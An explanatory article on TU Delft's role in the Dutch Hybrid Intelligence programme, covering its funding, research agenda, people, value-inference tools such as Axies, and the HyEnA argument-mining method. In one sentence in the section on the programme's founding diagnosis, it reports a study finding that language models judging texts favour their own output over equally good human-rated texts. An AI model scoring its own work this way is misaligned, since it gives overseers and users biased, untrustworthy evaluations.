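# TU Delft in the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence programme

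## The programme and Delft's role in it

Hybrid Intelligence is a ten-year Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. Six universities founded it in 2019: Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), Leiden University, Utrecht University and the University of Groningen. Frank van Harmelen, professor of AI at VU Amsterdam, leads it. Delft takes part mainly through the Interactive Intelligence group of Catholijn Jonker, a computer scientist who by 2019 had spent more than a decade on software that helps people negotiate.

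### The award

The programme's money comes from Gravitation, a scheme in which the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funds groups of leading researchers for ten years of fundamental work. NWO, the Dutch research council, selects the groups. The 2019 round awarded about €113 million to six programmes, including €19.0 million to Hybrid Intelligence, according to Delft Design for Values (2019), in *DDfV Researchers Co-Applicants in Two New NWO Gravitation Programmes*. Later accounts mostly round the grant to €20 million. The University of Groningen (2019) announced it on 30 August 2019, in *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence*, as "nearly" €20 million.

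The consortium held its kick-off meeting on 2 December 2019. TU Delft listed the consortium's headquarters as a new building on the VU campus. The programme ends in 2029. The University of Twente gives its start as 2019 in *Hybrid Intelligence*, while Leiden University gives 2020, when the research began, in *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre*. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, which is probably why van Harmelen now speaks of seven universities.

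### The research agenda

In August 2020, twenty-six members of the consortium set out their aims in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020). They define hybrid intelligence as human and machine intelligence combined in a way that extends people's abilities and does not replace them. They add that the combination should reach goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. The second requirement is much stricter. A program that lets a clerk finish the same forms in half the time extends the clerk's abilities but doesn't meet the second requirement, because the clerk could have finished the forms without it.

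The case for the programme was that AI already beat people at many tasks of pattern recognition, learning and optimisation, but fell short on general world knowledge, common sense and four things people do well: collaborating, adapting, acting responsibly and explaining themselves. Those four became the programme's research lines, abbreviated to CARE (collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable AI).

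The terms "value" and "norm" recur in all of them. A value is an abstract ideal, such as fairness or self-determination, that a person uses to justify choices. A norm is a rule or expectation about how to behave in a given setting, and it may serve one or more values. For example, "do not read other people's letters" is a norm that serves privacy. In the 2022 slides *Self-Reflective Hybrid Intelligence*, Jonker describes values as standards that people rank by importance and that carry over from one context to another. The way people express a value carries over less well, and Jonker concludes that AI has to be fitted to human values separately in each context.

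On collaborative AI, Akata and colleagues ask how to design a computational theory of mind that lets software plan joint work with a person. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe and want, which people use when they work together. This reasoning can be nested, as in "She thinks that I plan to go right". Earlier simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij found that nested reasoning helps in competitive, cooperative and mixed situations.

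Adaptive AI concerns how a learning system already in use can adjust to changes in teams, tasks and people's preferences without learning everything again from the start. The authors see an unresolved tension: the more freely a system adapts, the harder it is to guarantee its safety and to reconstruct why it made a particular decision in the past.

The responsible line covers how people reason about AI systems, such as who is liable for damage, and how the systems themselves reason about ethics. One of its questions is how to measure a system's ethical, legal and societal performance, so that engineers can compare a system they designed by hand with one that learned its behaviour. The authors describe an existing approach in which users tell a system their norms and values while it is running, because the right way to support a person depends heavily on context, above all with personal technology.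 Much of the later Delft work also starts from the idea that the right support depends on context.

On explainable AI, the agenda draws on research into everyday explanation. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect one or two causes rather than the whole chain, and fit an explanation to what the listener already believes. The resulting research question is how to communicate explanations so that they increase trust and make the collaboration work. Increasing trust is not quite the right goal, because a fluent explanation can also increase trust in a system that does not deserve it. Delft researchers have since worked on appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can reliably do.

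Seven of the 26 authors gave Delft as their affiliation. The university's record of Akata and colleagues lists Jonker, Mark Neerincx, Frans Oliehoek and Birna van Riemsdijk under Interactive Intelligence, Hayley Hung under pattern recognition, Virginia Dignum under information and communication technology, and Aimee van Wynsberghe under the ethics and philosophy of technology. In the biographies printed with the article, Dignum is already at Umeå University in Sweden and van Riemsdijk at Twente, so five of the seven were still at Delft when it appeared. *Computer*, the journal that published the article, gave it the best paper award for 2020.

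### Delft's part

Jonker has held several posts in the programme at once. *Research Projects & Programmes*, a page on Jonker's personal site, lists the roles of co-principal investigator, executive board member and member of a smaller group called the taskforce. By 2025 Jonker also coordinated the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, the programme's organisational home, and held chairs at Delft, Leiden and VU Amsterdam, according to the speaker's note for *Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence to Strengthen the Reflective and Learning Capacity of Organisations* (Jonker, 2025). The three appointments make it hard to separate Delft's contribution from those of the other two universities. Leiden University names Jonker as its own contact for the programme, and papers from the group often carry two or three affiliations.

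In a 2020 interview with TU Delft, Jonker compared a hybrid intelligent system to a sheepdog, which makes a shepherd better at herding sheep. Jonker said the Delft computer scientists would concentrate on dialogue, in which a person and a machine each explain how they see a shared problem and learn from the exchange. Coaching programs then held people's attention for a few weeks at most, and the hard part was building a real partner that would stay useful for far longer.

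The taskforce is meant to draw concrete results from the consortium's many separate projects. A Utrecht University vacancy notice from spring 2024, *Postdoc Position in the Science of Hybrid Intelligence*, named seven members. Four were at Delft: Jonker, Pradeep Murukannaiah, Catharine Oertel and Bernd Dudzik. The others were Pınar Yolum and Davide Dell'Anna at Utrecht and Davide Grossi at Groningen. Jonker's site confirms that Jonker is a member. The other six names come from the notice, with some support from *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes a good human-AI team that the same seven people published with Mireia Yurrita.

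Hung works on collaborative AI. In one of the programme's projects, which Hung described to ICT Research Platform Nederland's *I/O Magazine* (2023), Hung, Dudzik, the PhD student Tiffany Matej-Hrkalovic and the VU psychologist Daniel Balliet studied how people choose someone to work with, which Hung likened to a first date. The team ran experiments to find out whether a computer can detect social signals that predict the choice, and was still analysing the data at the end of 2023. According to an advertisement reposted by Magnet.me, *PhD position multimodal modeling of trust development for trust calibration*, Dudzik was also due to supervise a PhD project on modelling how trust in an AI system grows and falls, together with Neerincx, Balliet and Myrthe Tielman of Interactive Intelligence, though the plan may have changed since.

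Before joining the programme, Delft already had a tradition of design for values, in which engineers try to turn ethical values into product requirements. Jonker founded the Delft Design for Values Institute in 2017 with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. An example of the approach is the Pocket Negotiator, an earlier system of Jonker's that advises people during negotiations. Jonker told TU Delft that the system could have recommended a little lying, which might well have worked, but that Jonker left this option out. The institute connects Hybrid Intelligence to Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, another Gravitation programme from the same round. Van Harmelen said in Ammodo's *Frank van Harmelen* (2023) that the two consortia jointly supervise PhD students who are writing ethical guidelines for explainable AI.

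The Hybrid Intelligence programme is also linked to AiTech, a Delft programme on meaningful human control, through Jonker, who sits on AiTech's management board. Meaningful human control means that people, not the machine, keep control of what an automated system does and remain morally responsible for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, both at Delft, set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. In *Towards Self-reflective Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, a talk from the Hybrid Intelligence programme's fourth year, Jonker presented hybrid intelligence as a way to achieve such control, an idea developed with Murukannaiah and Luciano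 Siebert.

The 2022 slides by Jonker sketch a mechanism. A second program, which reasons with explicit rules, watches an opaque model from the outside and compares what goes in with what comes out. One of its rules is:

∀φ ∈ TF: |φ| > τ → |distr(I, φ) − distr(O, φ)| ≤ δ

Here φ is a group of people from TF, the set of groups to check, I is the model's input and O is its output. For every group larger than a threshold τ, the group's share of the output may differ from its share of the input by at most δ. If women are 40% of the applicants for a job and δ is five percentage points, a shortlist with 30% women breaks the rule, and the case goes to people. The check is attractive because nobody needs to understand the model's internal workings to run it. But someone still has to answer the moral questions of which groups belong in TF and whether fairness means equal proportions in this case.

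### Progress up to 2026

The programme hires its junior researchers in groups. *Hybrid Intelligence*, van Harmelen's slides from about the fifth year, lists 30 PhD candidates and postdocs in a first group (2020–2023), 20 in a second (2023–2026) and 25 whom the centre was about to hire for 2025–2028. It also lists 50 faculty members. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the "around eighty PhD students" that van Harmelen mentioned to Ammodo in September 2023. That figure may include candidates on other grants.

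By December 2023, most of the first group was close to finishing. When ICT Research Platform Nederland asked Hung for the most important result so far, the answer was the community itself, in which people who had never published together were now doing so. Although this is not a scientific finding, it is a fair answer four years into a ten-year grant.

The consortium also started a conference series, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI), which began in Amsterdam in 2022 and then moved to Munich and Malmö. Jonker and co-authors presented *Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Learning Organizations* (2025) at the fourth conference, in Pisa in June 2025. The fifth followed in 2026, and its proceedings include a proposal for a shared vocabulary that Tielman co-wrote, according to the publication list in Utrecht University's *Dr. D. (Davide) Dell'Anna*. Joshiya Mitsunaga hosts a podcast for a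 general audience, Hybrid Society, with Jonker and van Harmelen. It had seven episodes by 20 March 2026. Its guests included Enrico Liscio, a Delft postdoc, who discussed whose values shape AI, and Bram Renting of Leiden and Delft, who discussed negotiation by machines.

Neither NWO nor the centre appears to have published a mid-term review or an official count of papers, theses and systems. The agenda by Akata and colleagues had 347 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, by March 2026, but citations are a poor substitute for a review or an official count.

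The consortium has not settled how to recognise hybrid intelligence. The 2024 vacancy at Utrecht University was for someone to work out what levels of hybrid intelligence there are and how to measure them. *Chiara Natali* (Natali, 2026), a short introduction by a new postdoc at VU Amsterdam and Utrecht, describes a three-year project to define and assess "HI-ness". Until that project produces results, readers have to judge separately for each system whether it does anything that a person or a machine could not do alone.

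### The founding diagnosis and AI in 2026

The claim that AI lacks world knowledge and common sense was reasonable in 2020. VU Amsterdam's programme page, *Hybrid Intelligence*, still included it almost unchanged in December 2026. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, arrived between those dates.

Members of the consortium disagreed about what large language models meant for them. Hung told ICT Research Platform Nederland in 2023 that hybrid intelligence goes beyond what such models do, because most of its problems come with little data and because the models could not read a social situation or know what to say in it. Verheij, a professor at Groningen, called them a game changer and described ChatGPT as a form of hybrid intelligence, since a person converses with it and still has to think. An experiment with the PhD student Cor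 Steging also gave Verheij reason for caution. They had generated data from a rule of Dutch law on damages and trained a model on them. The model mostly gave the right answers but did not recover the structure of the rule. Because the model was trained for the experiment, the result does not tell us much about the large language models of 2026.

The programme's practical goal for science was a published paper with a computer as co-author, which VU Amsterdam's *Gravitation project* calls "A.I.nstein". Jonker told TU Delft in 2020 that such a co-author was "quite some way off". In the literal sense, one appeared within two months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when several papers and preprints listed the program as an author. In January 2023 the journal *Nature* ruled that it would not accept a language model as an author, because a program cannot take responsibility for the work. Jonker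 had described a more demanding role, in which an assistant searches the literature, checks whether anyone has already tested a hypothesis and helps to think out a research strategy, eventually contributing enough to earn credit as an author.

Van Harmelen's estimate of what AI can do for a scientist also dated quickly. In *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, a VU Amsterdam interview from before the Pisa conference, van Harmelen said that AI already did well at reviewing literature and analysing data but could not yet formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments. Yet the same interview mentions a Google program that collaborates with scientists as something that developed faster than expected. This is presumably the AI co-scientist, which Google introduced in February 2025 to propose hypotheses and research plans. However, van Harmelen had already admitted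 in the 2023 conversation with Ammodo to no longer predicting the future because of ChatGPT.

The part of the diagnosis about knowledge is therefore out of date as a description of AI in 2026, and VU Amsterdam should rewrite the page. The part about collaboration has held up better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models judging texts tend to score their own above others that people consider equally good, which is a flaw in a collaborator. Van Harmelen quotes a similar complaint that Dalibor Vasilic, a plastic surgeon in Rotterdam, made in 2022 about a robotic microscope: "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it". The microscope could not predict what Vasilic planned to do next, and more medical knowledge alone would not have fixed that.

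The programme's recent plans move in this direction. AcademicTransfer's *PostDoc in Hybrid Intelligence* advertised a project that combines large language models with a long-term memory stored as a knowledge graph (a network of explicit facts), so that an assistant giving medical advice can take account of a person's history. In 2025 Jonker described a gap between the knowledge in general models and the context in which people use them, and proposed bridging it with human expertise. This argument is better than the one from 2020 because it does not depend on the machine lacking knowledge. It also fits Delft's research on public decisions. How much a town should pay to keep wind turbines out of sight depends on what its residents value, which even a very knowledgeable model has to learn from them.

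## Finding and ranking citizens' values

For his doctorate at Delft, Enrico Liscio studied how software can learn from people what they value. *Context-specific value inference via hybrid intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) divides the task into three steps: find out which values matter in a decision, estimate how each person ranks them, and combine the rankings of many people. Liscio and colleagues tested the first two steps on what Dutch citizens had written about real policies in a type of online survey called participatory value evaluation.

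### Participatory value evaluation

In a participatory value evaluation, citizens choose among policy options under the same constraints as the government and may write down their reasons, which the Delft researchers call motivations. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) gives the example of a government with €20 million and four possible policies, which cost €5, €10, €15 and €20 million. Participants see what each policy would do and then recommend how to spend the money. Anyone who picks the most expensive policy has to give up the other three, whereas an ordinary opinion poll would let people support all four.

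Three researchers at Delft used the method in spring 2020, when the Dutch government was deciding which lockdown measures to relax. About 30,000 people chose among eight options after reading about the likely effects, for instance on the healthcare system. The researchers used these choices to work out how people traded one effect against another. Participants gave the same weight to preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as to preventing 168 among people over 70. They also disliked lifting restrictions only for particular groups because they wanted decisions to create unity, not division, a reason that could not be found by counting their choices.

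A smaller survey covered energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands. The organisers drew up six options in consultation with 45 citizens, and in April and May 2020 each participant divided 100 points among the options. Itten and Mouter (2022) report in *When digital mass participation meets citizen deliberation* that 1,376 people took part, about 2% of the inhabitants. A citizen forum then turned the results into recommendations, which the municipal council approved unanimously.

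### Axies

Research on values often starts from a general list. The best known, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, has ten values, including security, tradition and self-direction. Schwartz meant them to apply across cultures and situations, but knowing that residents value security does not tell a council much about where to put a solar park. Context-specific values, such as landscape preservation in energy policy, are defined for one kind of decision. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure for finding such values, in which a few people read opinions that software selects. Michiel van der Meer was at Leiden University and the other five authors were at Delft.

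Each annotator first works alone. The software shows an opinion, such as "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona", and the annotator considers what value lies behind it. The annotator can then add a value, with a name and keywords, to a personal list or improve one already on it. The values found in the Covid opinions include "Mental health", with the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress.

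The Covid survey produced 59,461 usable opinions, too many for anyone to read them all, so the order in which they are shown matters a great deal. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each opinion into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The software then measures how far each unread opinion is from the nearest one the group has already seen, and shows the farthest one next. For example, if an unread opinion is 0.2 away from one seen opinion and 0.9 away from another, its distance is 0.2. A second unread opinion that is 0.5 away from both has a distance of 0.5, so the software shows it first.

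"Covered" includes every opinion anyone in the group has seen and every value on the annotator's own list, so the annotators don't all read the same opinions. This is a form of active learning, which means choosing the examples people label next so that fewer labels are needed. Annotators stop when new opinions no longer change their lists. In the tests this took a little over an hour on average.

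The group then pools its lists and goes through them two values at a time. The software presents the most similar pair first, because those two are the most likely to be duplicates. Whoever proposed each value explains it, and the group merges the two, rewords them or leaves them alone. At the end, the annotators write a goal for each value, stating what a person who holds it is trying to achieve. Merging took just under two hours.

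The first tests involved 60 people, and in 2022 the team extended them to 80: six annotators, two policy experts and 72 crowd workers. The annotators formed two groups of three. Each group made one list from the Covid opinions and another from 3,221 opinions in the energy survey. The policy experts then rated how much it would help them to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list the value came from. For Covid decisions they rated the Covid values well above both Schwartz's values and the energy values, and for energy decisions they rated the energy values highest by a similarly large margin. A few broad values, such as "technological innovation" and "equal opportunities", scored below 3 out of 5 even in their own context.

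Crowd workers found the Axies values for Covid about as clear as Schwartz's general list, and the Axies values for energy less clear than both. "Distrust" was the least clear. Its goal was that big players such as the government should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems for them, which few people would guess from the name. The researchers suspect that the Covid values were easier to understand because everyone was living through the pandemic, while a value like "energy independence" is more specialised.

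The results changed when the crowd workers had to use the lists. They labelled 100 opinions from each survey, with three workers for every opinion and list. They recognised Axies values in the opinions significantly more often than Schwartz's, and agreed with one another significantly more when using the Axies lists. Agreement was still low for all the lists, and poor for Schwartz's. People apparently understand "self-direction" when they read the definition, but have trouble deciding whether a particular complaint about wind turbines is an example of it. The labelling result matters more than the clarity ratings for a council that wants to sort thousands of comments.

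The team also checked whether two groups working on the same opinions end up with the same values. Every value on one group's list had some counterpart on the other's, though the lists were not identical. For example, "planning for rainy days" in one energy list corresponded to "technical reliability" in the other. This was an easy test to pass, because two values counted as counterparts if workers had applied both to a single opinion.

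A more serious gap is that the team did not compare Axies with the same procedure without the software. Six people reading opinions in random order might have produced equally good lists. This comparison matters most because the method is supposed to show that people and software do better together.

### From choices to a ranking

Once the values are listed, the next step is to estimate how each person ranks them by importance. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tried this on the energy survey, in which 876 participants had written 3,229 motivations. Four annotators had already found 18 values in these motivations by hand, and the researchers kept the five that occurred at least 250 times. Because they did not use a list from Axies, the experiment does not show how well the two steps work together.

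Citizens' values are hard to infer from their choices because different values can lead to the same choice. A household may install solar panels to help the climate, to save money, or both. The team compared five ways of using choices and motivations, which it had first presented at the 2022 HHAI conference in Amsterdam.

The simplest method, called C, uses choices alone. It needs a table, VO, that records which values are relevant to which options. The researchers entered a 1 if at least 20 motivations in the whole survey connected the value with the option, and a 0 otherwise. A participant's points form a list, C, and the importance scores are:

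U = VO × C

Each value's score is the sum of the points given to the options to which it is relevant. In the researchers' example, a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness then ranks first with 100 points, followed by cooperation (80), nature and landscape (70), leadership (60), and self-determination (30).

The MC method gives motivations priority over choices. Suppose this participant writes only one motivation, for option 3 (leaving energy to the market), and it mentions only value 3, leadership. Three values currently rank above leadership: cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape. Since the participant did not mention them, MC treats them as irrelevant to option 3 for this person and sets their entries in that column to 0. Nature and landscape already had a 0 there, so only the other two lose points, 30 each.

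| Value | 1. Municipality leads (10 points) | 2. Residents do it themselves (20) | 3. Market decides (30) | 4. Large-scale generation in a few places (20) | 5. Storage (0) | 6. Major energy supplier (20) | Score from choices | Score after MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 70 |
| 2. Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
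| 3. Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 4. Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 5. Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The new scores are {70, 70, 60, 50, 30}. Leadership now ranks above cooperation, although its score did not rise, and cost-effectiveness shares first place with nature and landscape. MC relies on a strong assumption here, because people who write one sentence in a survey leave out many things they care about.

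The other three methods also use motivations. M ignores the points and counts how often each value occurs in a person's motivations. TB uses motivations only to break ties. MO compares the motivations for different options. If someone defends option 1 with leadership and option 2 with self-determination, MO removes self-determination from option 1 and leadership from option 2. The researchers also combined MO, MC and TB by running them one after another.

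### Tests on the energy survey

To judge the methods, two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' points and motivations. They compared pairs of values and decided which mattered more to the participant, without seeing the computed rankings. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as choices alone. Motivations alone did nearly as well as the combined method, so the points added little to what people had written.

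The figure of 2.64 should be treated with some caution because the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and the rest were dropped. The researchers also selected pairs on which the methods gave different answers, which makes the gap between methods look larger than it would on ordinary pairs. Using choices alone was also a weak baseline, because cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options in the starting table, so it receives all 100 points and ranks first for everyone, whatever they chose.

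Still, a council would get quite different advice depending on the method. On average, leadership was at the bottom of the rankings based on choices and at the top of those based on motivations. One possible reason is that some participants were just repeating the survey's wording. Of the 458 times that annotators found leadership in a motivation, 349 were in defence of option 1, which says that the municipality "takes the lead". Also, 500 of the 1,376 participants wrote no motivation, so the points are the only evidence of their values.

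Liscio and colleagues also wanted software to find the values in the motivations, so that the method could run during a live consultation. They trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model from 2020, on the annotators' labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.64 out of 1, a measure that falls when a model misses values or reports ones that are not there. The researchers then proposed that the software check its interpretation with some participants and learn from their answers, starting with the people whose choices and motivations gave the most different rankings.

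In a simulation with the existing labels, this did not clearly beat picking participants at random or a standard technique in which the model asks about the texts it is least sure of. The way the researchers measured inconsistency probably explains part of this. A pair of values in opposite order adds 2 to the distance between two rankings, and a pair that is tied in only one of them adds 1. Five values make ten pairs, so a participant whose motivations mention none of the five has a ranking made up entirely of ties, which is 10 away from any ranking without ties. The average distance in the survey was 8.0. The software therefore tended to pick people who had written little, when the researchers were looking for people who had contradicted themselves.

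### Do stated reasons reveal values?

The methods that put motivations first rest on an idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". People who value privacy, for example, will treat a decision's effect on their privacy as a reason for or against it. Liscio and colleagues infer that if someone makes a choice by weighing values, those values should appear in their motivation for it.

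People may not choose in this way. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions rather than reasoning. If so, the reasons people give may be rationalisations. A resident who hates the thought of turbines behind the garden may write about protecting the Frisian landscape because that sounds better in a municipal survey. The researchers respond in a footnote that they are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. They treat valuing as a deliberative process that can support participation and make it more legitimate.

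This answer is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. The ranking then summarises the reasons people are willing to give, which may not be what motivates them. Such reasons are very useful to a council that has to defend its policy in public, but less useful for predicting who will protest once construction starts. The test with the two evaluators cannot settle this, because the evaluators read the same motivations and could not tell sincere reasons from convenient ones.

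Inferring values from behaviour alone is difficult because many different sets of values can explain the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Spain, nevertheless do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithms use agents' behaviour to learn what each value means in that setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The team tested them in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The researchers built the simulated agents to act on their values, but it is doubtful whether people always do so.

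A ranking of values may not stay valid for long. One argument for asking about values is that they are more stable than opinions about particular policies, so a council can use them again for later decisions. But Dutch doctoral candidates defend a set of short propositions along with the thesis, and the first of Liscio's is that people construct their value preferences at the time of the decision. If that is right, a ranking from 2020 may be of little use for the next energy plan. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, similarly argue that values shift with time and context, and that methods for estimating them should allow for this. Frank Dignum also co-wrote the Hybrid Intelligence research agenda.

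### Newer language models

In the energy study, correct labels mattered most for the quality of the rankings. Better language models should therefore improve the rankings, as RobBERT is now very old.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments*, Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert (2025) made one of the first attempts to use a large language model for this task. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, a list of values and asked it which of them lay behind an argument. It did almost as well as an older model trained specially for the task. Later that year, the method in *EAVIT* (2025), which also uses large language models, consistently outperformed traditional techniques.

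*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used Claude models to extract values from 308,210 conversations between Claude and its users, without a starting list. The models found 3,307 values expressed by the AI and 2,483 expressed by people, and human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time. The Axies annotators, by comparison, spent several hours on each list and read only a small part of the opinions. A model can now read all of them, so choosing which opinion to show next matters much less for building a list.

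But citizens can't be asked to rank 2,483 values. Someone still has to decide which ones are the same and which matter to the decision, as the Axies groups did when they merged their lists. Axies annotators also look for values that people leave unstated, whereas Huang and colleagues, to protect privacy, recorded human values only where people stated them explicitly, and found none in 54.9% of the conversations.

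*Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) offers another way to decide which labels need checking. Three large language models from different companies label the values in news reports. A label counts as reliable only if all three agree, and the rest go through a further check. The labels also show whether an action supports a value or goes against it. The energy survey's annotators marked only values that supported a choice, which Liscio and colleagues list among the limits of their study.

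More capable models do not remove the disagreement between human readers. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five computer science students to label 50 motivations from the same energy survey with 54 general values based on Schwartz's, which the team then grouped into 20 broader ones. The students' agreement on values was 0.0144, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Delft team therefore tried to predict how each student would read a text instead of looking for a single correct answer. This is also one of the studies with a documented link to the programme, since its acknowledgement credits Liscio's part to the Hybrid Intelligence Centre and to AlgoSoc, another Gravitation programme.

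The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small one from 2024. Its average F1 score was 0.217 without any information about the student, and about 0.35 when it was also given the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for ten motivations, including the one in question. The best result, 0.444, was for the student who knew most about value theory. A stronger model would probably imitate all five students better, but its labels would still not show which of them had understood the resident. The resident could judge that, and Liscio and colleagues consider consulting the participants themselves the most effective remedy.

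## Summarising public opinion without losing minority views

Officials cannot read thousands of comments before every decision, so someone has to reduce them to a list of arguments. Automatic summaries tend to favour common arguments. If 300 residents write that closed cafés are losing money and two write that teenagers are getting no exercise, the summary may omit the argument about exercise, although it could matter just as much to the decision.

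Michiel van der Meer, who had also worked on Axies, studied this problem for a doctorate at Leiden University. Jonker and Pradeep Murukannaiah of Delft supervised it with Piek Vossen of VU Amsterdam. The Hybrid Intelligence grant funded the work, according to *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence* (van der Meer, 2025).

### How HyEnA works

HyEnA, short for "hybrid extraction of arguments", is a method in which crowd workers and software produce the list together. The researchers presented it at the 2022 HHAI conference and extended it in *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues, 2024). Two of the six authors were at Leiden, three at Delft and one at VU Amsterdam.

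They tested it on the Covid survey from spring 2020, using 36,781 motivations from 26,293 people. The motivations concerned three proposals: letting young people meet in small groups, lifting all restrictions for people who were immune, and reopening hospitality and entertainment. Software translated the motivations from Dutch into English so that workers from many countries could take part.

For each proposal, five workers read 51 motivations each. The software picks the first at random. After that, it works much like Axies. It finds the five motivations that differ most in meaning from what the worker has already read and written down, then shows the one that a separate model rates as the clearest argument. The worker decides whether the motivation contains an argument and writes down any new one in general terms. One worker turned a comment that began "Our daughter misses her friends so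 much" into "Positive for the psychological health of children". Workers skipped about half of the motivations, mostly because they found no clear argument, and wrote down 15 arguments each on average.

The 15 workers' lists contained 226 arguments, many of them duplicates. Comparing every pair of arguments on the same proposal would take almost 8,600 judgments, so the software reduces the number. It gives each pair two similarity scores, one based on the meaning of the text and one on the topics that workers assigned to the arguments. It then arranges pairs in chains in which each pair scores at least as high as the one before it on both measures.

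Suppose a chain has seven pairs of arguments, ordered from least to most similar. Workers judge the fourth pair first. If they consider its two arguments the same, the software labels pairs five to seven "same". Workers then judge the second pair. If they call it different, the software labels the first pair "different", and workers judge the third, so they have judged three pairs instead of seven. In the experiment, this method left 3,302 pairs for people to judge, about 60% fewer than without the software.

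The resulting labels often conflict. For example, argument A may be labelled the same as B, and B the same as C, but A and C different. A clustering algorithm therefore looks for groups with as few "different" pairs inside them as possible. It produced 20 groups for the proposal on young people, 14 for the one on immunity and 18 for the one on reopening. The journal version added a final step, in which ChatGPT wrote one sentence to represent each group.

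### HyEnA against software and experts

The researchers compared HyEnA with an automatic method from 2020, which selects well-written comments as candidate arguments and matches the other comments to them. Among the motivations that HyEnA's workers had read, average coverage, the share that a method links to an argument, was 0.34 for HyEnA and 0.16 for the automatic method. Precision, the share of links that other crowd workers judged correct, was 0.80 for HyEnA and 0.56 for the automatic method. In a separate comparison, letting ChatGPT write the final arguments lowered HyEnA's precision slightly, from 0.789 to 0.765.

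The coverage test favours HyEnA, because its list came from those same motivations. When the researchers counted everything each method had processed, HyEnA was only slightly ahead on two proposals and behind on the one about immunity. More importantly, the automatic method's coverage halved when it moved from the full collection to the varied selection HyEnA's workers had read. It did well on the full collection partly because many people repeat the same points.

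Six experts had already analysed the survey by hand. They read the comments of 2,237 participants, which the researchers estimate contained about 3,100 motivations, while HyEnA's workers read 765. The expert lists and HyEnA's lists shared 25 arguments. Another ten appeared only in HyEnA's lists, and five only in the experts'. Seven of the ten new arguments concerned young people, including one about their physical well-being. On reopening, however, HyEnA added only one argument and missed four, including that reopening would help to build herd immunity.

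HyEnA requires less reading, but not necessarily less work. Only 15 of the 278 workers who helped to make the lists read motivations. Another 243 compared pairs of arguments, with three people judging each pair, for a total of nearly 10,000 judgments. They agreed rather poorly about which arguments were the same. A council choosing between HyEnA and six experts would need to know the total hours and cost of each, as well as the number of comments read.

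### What automatic summaries miss

In *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024), van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues tested how well other automatic methods, including a large language model, handled arguments that few people make, disagreement between annotators, and comments from different sources.

The team used three systems: ChatGPT, IBM's Debater, and SMatchToPR, which had won a competition in this kind of summarising. Each system wrote the main arguments in a debate and, as a separate task, matched comments to a given list of arguments. There were three datasets. ArgKP contains arguments that people wrote for a research project, but excludes the rarest ones. Perspectrum comes from debate websites, and the third dataset was the output of HyEnA. The matching scores below run from 0 to 1.

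| Dataset | SMatchToPR (large version) | Debater | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid survey | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| ArgKP | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Perspectrum | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

To test how well the systems handled rare arguments, the researchers scored them using only the arguments with the fewest matching comments. ChatGPT's scores fell on all three datasets. SMatchToPR's score barely changed on Perspectrum, which was part of its training data, so a drop is not inevitable. The rare arguments also differed from the common ones in more than wording. In the Covid data, 64% of the noun phrases in the comments behind the rare arguments did not appear in the comments behind the more frequent ones.

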